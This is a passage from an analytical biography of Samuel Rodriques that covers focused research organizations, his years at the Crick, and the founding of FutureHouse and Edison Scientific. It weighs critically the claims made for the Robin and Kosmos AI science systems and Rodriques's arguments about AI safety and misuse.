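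The most important of these concerns targets. The thesis called for each FRO to fix its metrics at the outset, and Convergent's early proposals copied DARPA's numerical milestones, but these proved hard to set years ahead. Convergent now recommends a stable long-term goal, adaptable intermediate goals, and short-term plans that teams revise several times a year. It also sets points at which a team should consider stopping. This is more realistic, but it weakens one of the proposal's main safeguards. Fixed targets were meant to prevent mission creep, and without them a funder can less easily tell it from a sensible change of plan.

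Funding has also been less predictable than assumed in the memo. FROs sometimes need more money partway through, when it is hard to raise, so Convergent tries to secure as much of the budget as possible before launch. It is also looking for ways to start projects with just enough money to test whether a full FRO is practical. In 2025, its FROs usually had 10 to 30 staff and $20 million to $50 million over three to seven years, making them somewhat smaller than those in the memo.

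Many founders had never managed a growing team, and Convergent now advises them to use executive coaches and hire managers from industry early. FROs also have to persuade other researchers to adopt their tools, which takes work similar to developing and selling a product. Each FRO now recruits a committee of experts to help.

A harder objection is that universities or existing institutes might have done as well with the same money. Marblestone told MIT that no other entity could have released the FROs' tools, but no funder has tested this by giving comparable projects to both kinds of organization. He also thinks FROs should be judged over about ten years, an age the oldest will reach in 2031.

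### Adoption by governments

The British government backed FROs before the US government had a programme for them. In August 2022 the think tank The Entrepreneurs Network promoted the model to a British audience in *A New Model for Science*. A government scheme later gave initial support to Bind Research, an FRO that studies proteins without a fixed shape, which are difficult targets for drugs. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also worked with Convergent on an open call that drew nearly 100 applications. Five teams won places on a six-month programme to develop their plans.

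In the United States, Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed 25 federally funded "X-Labs" in August 2025. One of his categories closely resembles the FRO. That December the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, announced Tech Labs, a plan to fund full-time teams outside universities. Zhang (2025) reported in *NSF to Issue Large, ‘Flexible’ Grants to Nontraditional Teams* that each award would be worth $10 million to $50 million a year for at least four years. A team could receive several times as much as a typical FRO.

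In May 2026 NSF renamed the plan X-Labs and committed $1.5 billion over ten years, the amount Rodriques had once suggested spending every year. The first call covered scientific instruments and quantum systems, and NSF announced three more topics in September. Selected teams first receive up to $1.5 million for nine months of planning, and those that advance can then receive up to $50 million a year. At that maximum, the budget would support only seven teams for four years.

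NSF had expected to choose teams in the first half of 2026. Its programme page still listed no winners in early December, when the planning phase was due to begin, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. When NSF launched the programme, it faced proposed cuts of more than half its budget, R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund generational breakthrough* reported.

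Rodriques and Marblestone influenced X-Labs but did not design it. NSF credits think tanks, experts on how science works and congressional commissions, without naming individuals. It wants teams to produce "commercially viable platforms" ready for private investment. But Rodriques had argued in the Federation of American Scientists interview that an FRO programme should be able to support work far from the market, including open-source projects, because the private sector already does work closer to the market well.

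By then he had relaxed several parts of the original design. He told the interviewer that an organization's form should follow from its mission, so it might run for three years or seven, or have three separate projects. He disagreed strongly with founders who thought that secure funding let them ignore publishing and fundraising, because both bring feedback. He called the FRO model "still an experiment" and described FutureHouse, his own nonprofit, as "a bit different from a canonical FRO".

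Marblestone moved from chief executive of Convergent Research to an advisory role on December 1, 2026, as the organization had announced a month earlier.

### The laboratory at the Crick

Rodriques obtained his post at the Crick in the spring of 2020 and opened the Applied Biotechnology Laboratory there in January 2021. After about a year, he decided not to stay in Britain permanently, and in the second half of 2023 he moved to San Francisco to found FutureHouse. He was therefore active in London for about two and a half years, but he formally remained a group leader, the head of an independent laboratory, until April 7, 2025.

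The laboratory combined engineering with an interest in starting companies. The Allen Institute lists the laboratory's work as new viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells), diagnostic tests for cancer and Alzheimer's disease, and ways to map connections between neurons. Members also continued working on Slide-seq and RNA timestamps, the two sequencing methods from Rodriques's doctoral years. According to the Applied Biotechnology Laboratory's page, some of the Slide-seq work involved researchers from other Crick groups, including a clinical fellow from Charles Swanton's laboratory. The page lists eight members' projects as not yet public.

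Part of the brain-mapping work became public in December 2024, when E11 Bio announced PRISM. Payne describes the hippocampus study as a collaboration between E11 Bio and the laboratories of Rodriques, Boyden and Joergen Kornfeld. The project thus brought together an FRO and academic laboratories, as the thesis had recommended. Because the work was shared, it is difficult to say how much of the result came from the Crick.

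### The essay on leaving Europe

Four days after leaving the Crick, Rodriques (2025) explained his departure in *Why I Left European Science*. He had always told himself that he would become an academic only if he could avoid writing grants, teaching and working towards tenure. The Crick offered him a post with none of these duties, along with almost $1 million a year for staff, materials and shared facilities, and a generous equipment budget. He says it "delivered on its promises". He praises its director, Paul Nurse, and several other executives for backing him whenever he needed something, and he urges Britain to increase the institute's funding.

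Many of his complaints are about procedure. One Friday afternoon, he brought samples to the sequencing facility and learned that staff would not process his request form until the week after next, because the person responsible would be away. They would then arrange a meeting to discuss what he needed. A suitable machine stood idle nearby, but he could not use it. Another time, safety regulators inspected his laboratory because he had stacked two ovens, which were designed to be stacked, without filing a risk assessment.

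Rodriques considers culture the larger problem. After he argued for an ambitious screening facility, another group leader joked about his American energy: "Stay here for three years, and we'll beat it out of you." Rodriques thought people further from the top executives were too willing to accept second place. He also says he lost promising students and postdocs to San Francisco and Boston, where they could find more collaborators.

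The incidents are specific and plausible, but Rodriques generalises about Europe from his own experience at one institute. He does not compare waiting times, recruitment or research output in Europe and the United States. The rules about sequencing machines and ovens may show only that the Crick was cautious about shared equipment and safety, not that its culture penalised ambition. His account of recruitment better supports his own decision to leave, since a laboratory that cannot hire the people it wants is at a disadvantage.

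But Rodriques also says that Britain has many excellent researchers, and he praises ARIA for moving fast and supporting unconventional research, including FROs.

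## Founding FutureHouse in 2023 and leading it since

FutureHouse is Rodriques's response to the problem of unread literature, which he noticed during his doctorate. He told Winn that even someone who had read everything about the brain could not assemble it into a comprehensive theory. In a 2024 interview with Freethink, he argued more broadly that science has slowed down this century, partly because there is now too much knowledge to sift through. Rodriques (2023), in *Announcing FutureHouse*, also pointed out that one biology experiment can test tens of thousands of hypotheses, more than any scientist has time to think of.

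Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, seemed to offer a way past these limits. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Rodriques saw a path towards models that could produce scientific insights on their own. Other groups were training models on DNA or protein sequences. He considers that work powerful, but argues that scientists can express discoveries, hypotheses and reasoning only in ordinary language. Text still leaves out practical knowledge that scientists never write down, and by June 2025 FutureHouse was trying to build this knowledge into its systems.

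### Andrew White and ChemCrow

Around the time of ChatGPT's release, Rodriques met Andrew White, a computational chemist at the University of Rochester who had early access to GPT-4. White was one of the main creators of ChemCrow, an early agent for chemistry. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools such as search or code. ChemCrow could design chemical reactions and carry them out, and Rodriques took it as evidence that agents could soon do useful work in biology.

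FutureHouse's larger goal was to build an "AI scientist", which it defines as a system that repeatedly generates hypotheses from its model of some part of the world and updates that model as new data arrive. It distinguishes this from an AI assistant, which carries out a specific task such as a literature search. To meet FutureHouse's test of success, the system should be able to take on a quest from a person, such as working out how the human brain works, then form hypotheses, conduct experiments, analyse the data and write a paper.

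In practice, FutureHouse and others use the term more loosely. In *Quo Vadis?*, a survey of AI in research, Jedlička (2026) notes that people often apply it to groups of agents that do parts of the scientific process under expert oversight.

### Who founded FutureHouse

Accounts differ on who founded FutureHouse. In August 2023, before the organization had a public name, Semafor reported that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was building a nonprofit for AI and science and had already hired Rodriques and White to lead it. Unnamed people familiar with the plans said that Schmidt would provide most of the money himself and had modeled the nonprofit on OpenAI. Rodriques's job was to set up the organization. He and White did not respond to requests for comment, and Schmidt's spokespeople declined to comment.

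In the November announcement, Rodriques said that Schmidt, a backer, gave the team "extraordinary freedom". White was joining as Head of Science. Rodriques credited Tony Kulesa with working with him on FutureHouse "since the very beginning". Kulesa joined the board, along with Adam Marblestone and Tom Kalil, who had helped develop the FRO idea. The first technical staff were Sam Cox, Jakub Lála, Mike Hammerling and Jon Laurent.

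Later pages simplify this history. In August 2025 FutureHouse called Rodriques and White co-founders and dated the founding to November 2023, although its website gives September 2023 as the launch date. A 2026 biography on the Milken Institute's site calls Rodriques the founder and does not mention White, at least in its opening lines.

These accounts are mostly compatible. White's X profile listed a job at a "stealth AI x Bio Institute" in August 2023, so he was involved before the announcement, and calling him a "co-founder" is reasonable. Schmidt was clearly more than a passive donor, and had published an essay that July on how AI would transform science. But Rodriques had argued in April 2023 that AI researchers and biologists needed to work in one organization, so the idea was not simply Schmidt's. Public sources don't show whether Schmidt approached Rodriques or Rodriques approached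 Schmidt.

### The 2023 plan

Rodriques gave FutureHouse a ten-year mission to build "semi-autonomous AIs for scientific research" and based it on three hypotheses. The first was that a team could already build all the key components of an AI scientist. The second was that the work needed human scientists, because science lacks the fixed rules and clear winning conditions of games such as Go. FutureHouse would therefore run its own biology laboratory, where researchers would use the AI on real projects. The third was that an AI scientist would be a step towards more capable and better-aligned general AI.

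To measure progress, the team kept a "Challenge Book" of tasks that an AI scientist should be able to do. An easy task was designing primers, the short pieces of DNA needed to copy a gene, for moving a fluorescent protein's gene into a standard carrier. A harder one was explaining why one cell did not group with the others in a dataset. Rodriques told Endpoints News (*Backed by ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt, a new nonprofit*) that a task went into the book when a researcher thought, "Goddammit, there should really be an AI that can do this for me". At the time, no AI system could complete even the simplest tasks.

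Like an FRO, FutureHouse is an independent, philanthropically funded nonprofit with a full-time team. But it began with a ten-year mission, no single product and no stated closing date. The Challenge Book is also a weaker check than an FRO's numerical targets, because FutureHouse chooses its own tasks and can keep adding to them. FutureHouse therefore has less protection than an FRO against the institutional drift that Rodriques warned about in his thesis.

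### Two claims about safety

AI researchers call a system aligned if it pursues the goals people intend. Rodriques argues that an AI scientist would help with alignment. His argument starts from scientific reasoning, which he defines as forming a model of the world and updating it under uncertainty, and which he considers an essential part of human cognition. Because so much of biology is unknown, a system cannot succeed there by repeating answers from its training data, so biology is a good place to test whether it is actually reasoning.

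This is a good argument for using biology to measure capability, but it does not establish anything about alignment. A system can form accurate beliefs and still pursue harmful goals, and better reasoning would then make it more dangerous. Rodriques could have argued that a habit of checking claims against evidence makes a system more honest or easier to supervise, but he did not do so in the announcement. FutureHouse's later work comes closest to this with Kosmos, its 2025 system, which lets users trace each conclusion to a passage in a paper or to lines of code. This helps people catch mistakes but does not control the system's goals.

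Rodriques also claimed that a nonprofit has a "unique ability to prioritize responsible use of AI". This is plausible, since a nonprofit has no investors who need a return, so it can more easily delay or withhold a product. But having that ability doesn't commit a nonprofit to using it, and Rodriques did not name any tests that a system would have to pass before release, or anyone outside the organization who could block a release.

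When Freethink asked Rodriques about biological weapons in 2024, he said he had long-term concerns, and that FutureHouse consulted "the right people" and evaluated its models for danger before releasing them. In the short term, he thought the main obstacle to misuse was access to a good laboratory and materials. That is a real barrier, but it does not stop people who already have a laboratory and lack the expertise that a system like FutureHouse's supplies. The barrier would also weaken if laboratory robots became common, and in the same interview he said he hoped to see the first useful ones within five years.

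Rodriques told Freethink that AI is a tool and that people should decide what it works on. He expected them to keep this role because running AI systems costs money, so someone has to choose between projects. FutureHouse was then running experiments that could cost $100,000 each in AI use. This economic reason for human control weakens as costs fall, and a year later a run of Kosmos cost $200.

There is still little public detail on misuse. Rodriques does not discuss it in his announcements of Kosmos, Edison Scientific and its funding, or the company's first two drug development partnerships in 2026.

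### From PaperQA to Robin

FutureHouse started with tools for searching the scientific literature. PaperQA2, released in September 2024, searches for papers, examines the results and keeps searching until it has enough to answer the question. FutureHouse had doctoral students and postdocs check the factual accuracy of PaperQA2's articles and Wikipedia articles on the same topics, and on average they found more errors in Wikipedia's. Rodriques still expected scientists to write reviews, because readers want to know what particular experts think. A companion tool called Has Anyone told scientists whether anybody had already tried a given experiment.

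In May 2025 FutureHouse put its agents on a public platform, renaming PaperQA to Crow and Has Anyone to Owl. Falcon reviewed larger numbers of sources, Phoenix planned chemistry experiments, and Finch analysed biological data. Rodriques told Winn that people who wanted speculation got more from OpenAI's deep research tool, while FutureHouse's agents were better for faithful literature reviews. In June FutureHouse released ether0, a reasoning model for chemistry with 24 billion parameters, and made its weights public.

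On May 20, 2025, FutureHouse announced Robin, a system that combined several agents. Robin identified a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible blindness, though only clinical trials can show whether the drug helps patients. FutureHouse called this its first AI-generated discovery and said that Robin had automated the "key intellectual steps" of the scientific process. That wording excludes physical laboratory work, so Robin did not meet FutureHouse's own test for an AI scientist. *Nature* published the study in May 2026 alongside one on Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, according to Particle.news's *DeepMind and Edison Publish AI ‘Scientist’ Systems as Edison Seals Incyte Deal*.

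### Kosmos

A language model can only work with a limited amount of text at once, which restricted how many steps Robin could take. *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025) introduced a successor that stores findings from hundreds of agent runs in a structured "world model", so that later steps can build on earlier ones. In a single run, Kosmos reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of analysis code. Ludovico Mitchener led its design and engineering, White designed the world model, Michaela Hinks managed the project, and Rodriques oversaw the scientific work.

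Kosmos's conclusions were accurate 79.4% of the time. If an argument depended on ten of them and mistakes were independent, all ten would be correct only about 10% of the time (0.794¹⁰ ≈ 0.10). Scientists therefore have to check the steps, so the links to code and papers are important.

Rodriques and Hinks described seven discoveries, three of which reproduced earlier human findings. In one, Kosmos identified humidity during heating as the main factor in the efficiency of a type of solar cell. The other four were new. The most notable concerned neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where Alzheimer's disease first causes the protein tau to build up. Kosmos analysed gene expression in young and old mice and found that these neurons use flippase genes less with age. Flippases help keep an "eat me" signal off the cell surface, so their loss might lead the brain's immune cells to destroy the neurons.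 The team found a similar decline in data from people with early Alzheimer's. This supports the link between flippases and the disease but does not show that one causes the other, and laboratory tests were still under way at the time.

The best-known claim about Kosmos is that it does six months of work in a day. Rodriques and Hinks asked seven scientists who had tried the system how long they would have needed to reach the same conclusions, and the average was 6.14 months. They acknowledged that such estimates are "intrinsically suspect" and offered two checks. The three reproduced findings had each taken people about four months. They also estimated the human time in an average run as

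T = 0.25P + 2A hours

where P is the number of papers, at 15 minutes each, and A is the number of data analyses, at two hours each. This came to about 4.1 months of full-time work. With 1,500 papers, reading accounts for 375 hours, and the remainder implies roughly 170 analyses.

Both checks have problems. The formula counts every paper and analysis as necessary, but Kosmos often pursues findings that are statistically significant and scientifically irrelevant, and a good scientist would skip many of those steps. The account of the comparison with earlier discoveries is inconsistent. Rodriques and Hinks say in one passage that all three findings were unpublished or appeared after the models' training data ended, but in another that the finding on connections between neurons came out before that date, which leaves only two valid tests. The evidence supports a saving of months on some tasks,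 but FutureHouse's website now states the six-month figure as a general fact.

According to the Milken Institute biography, Kosmos has produced more than 10,000 new scientific findings since its launch. At the accuracy rate measured in 2025, about 2,000 of them would be wrong.

### Edison Scientific

On November 5, 2025, the day Kosmos came out, FutureHouse launched a for-profit company, Edison Scientific, and transferred its platform to the new company. In *Announcing Edison Scientific*, Rodriques and White (2025) said that users had overwhelmed them with requests for more capacity, and that senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had contacted them. They argued that investors rather than donors should pay for billing systems, marketing and customer support, because investors could provide more money faster and philanthropic funds could then go to basic research that nobody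 else would finance.

Part of FutureHouse's staff moved to Edison Scientific. Rodriques and White said they would run both organizations "for the time being" under strict conflict-of-interest controls, which they did not describe. Rodriques is Edison's chief executive, and the company lists White as co-founder and chief technology officer.

In December 2025, Rodriques and White announced a $70 million seed round for Edison, led by Triatomic Capital, Spark Capital and an unnamed biotechnology investor (*We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science*). They said they were aiming for "cures for all diseases by mid-century". Bloomberg put the company's valuation at $250 million, according to Ben's Bites (*Edison, which last month released AI tool Kosmos*).

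Edison then turned towards drug companies:

- In May 2026 it agreed to deploy Kosmos at Incyte, initially to find and validate drug targets and to connect laboratory results with patient data, as Rodriques (2026), in *Building AI-Native Biopharma*, explained. Incyte's head of research, Pablo Cagnoni, said that the company's data could also help train Kosmos, according to Fierce Biotech's *Incyte inks deal with Edison Scientific to train AI through drug discovery*.
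- In June it joined Population Health Partners, a biotechnology incubator, to create companies that treat common diseases. Rodriques (2026), in *Creating Novel Biotechs Focused on Population-Scale Diseases*, said that they would start with a drug already in clinical development and use Kosmos to help write applications for human trials.
- In October it agreed to deploy Kosmos across Pfizer's research and development, including cancer and immunology, according to a news summary on Simplify's *Edison Scientific* page.

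These agreements show that drug companies want to use Kosmos. Evidence that it shortens drug development will take years, since by Rodriques's figures a drug typically takes 10.5 years to go from its first human trial to approval.

The founders' financial argument is reasonable, but the spinout weakens the case Rodriques made for a nonprofit in 2023. He wrote that FutureHouse could stay focused on its mission even if that took it away from commercially valuable targets such as drugs, but drugs are now Edison's main business. The spinout also weakens his claim about responsible use, because the company, not the nonprofit, now decides who can use Kosmos and on what terms.

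In December 2025 Rodriques and White said they would give academics and students 650 free credits a month, enough for three Kosmos runs. They said the offer would run "indefinitely" but warned that they could not promise it forever. Five months later, Edison replaced the monthly credits for academics with a single grant of 2,000 credits, about three months' worth, and promised a new free tier within a few months. Researchers had to apply to use the rebuilt Kosmos, a restriction Rodriques attributed to limited capacity.

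Some of the public benefit remains, since PaperQA is still open source, users still get a small free allowance for the basic agents, and FutureHouse continues to work on fundamental biology. Semafor noted in 2023 that OpenAI's nonprofit "essentially became a for-profit". FutureHouse has instead remained a nonprofit alongside the company, although the same two people lead both.

### Forecasts and results

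Rodriques has made several predictions with dates, most of them in the 2023 announcement and the Freethink interview.

| Made in | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Semi-autonomous AI for research within ten years | Early for literature search and data analysis, which Kosmos combined after two years; laboratory work is a separate problem |
| 2024 | "Really high-quality discoveries" by AI within two to three years | Robin's drug candidate and Kosmos's findings arrived in time, but their medical value is unproven |
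| 2024 | Robots that can use ordinary laboratory equipment within five years | Open until 2029 |
| 2024 | Nobel Prize-winning discoveries by AI by 2050 | Open |

Rodriques underestimated how quickly AI software would progress. He and White wrote in 2025 that they had expected even semi-autonomous research agents to take ten years, but that almost everything they tried had "just worked". He also predicted that AI would become good at generating hypotheses and analysing data long before it could do laboratory work, and FutureHouse's systems have developed in that order. He thought a robot able to anaesthetise a mouse and inject its tail vein was still very far away.

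His forecast about discoveries depends on his view, which he described to Freethink, that language models will surpass people at having ideas because they can generate and test so many. If a model produced 100,000 ideas, he suggested, one might be Einstein's insight about the speed of light, and the model could then work out which idea was right. That last step is the difficult part, because a convincing test in biology often needs an experiment, however much computing is available. Kosmos has a related problem. Scientists judged that longer runs did proportionally more work, but Rodriques and Hinks found that these runs were also more likely to follow spurious correlations. They expected runs to become less valuable beyond some length.
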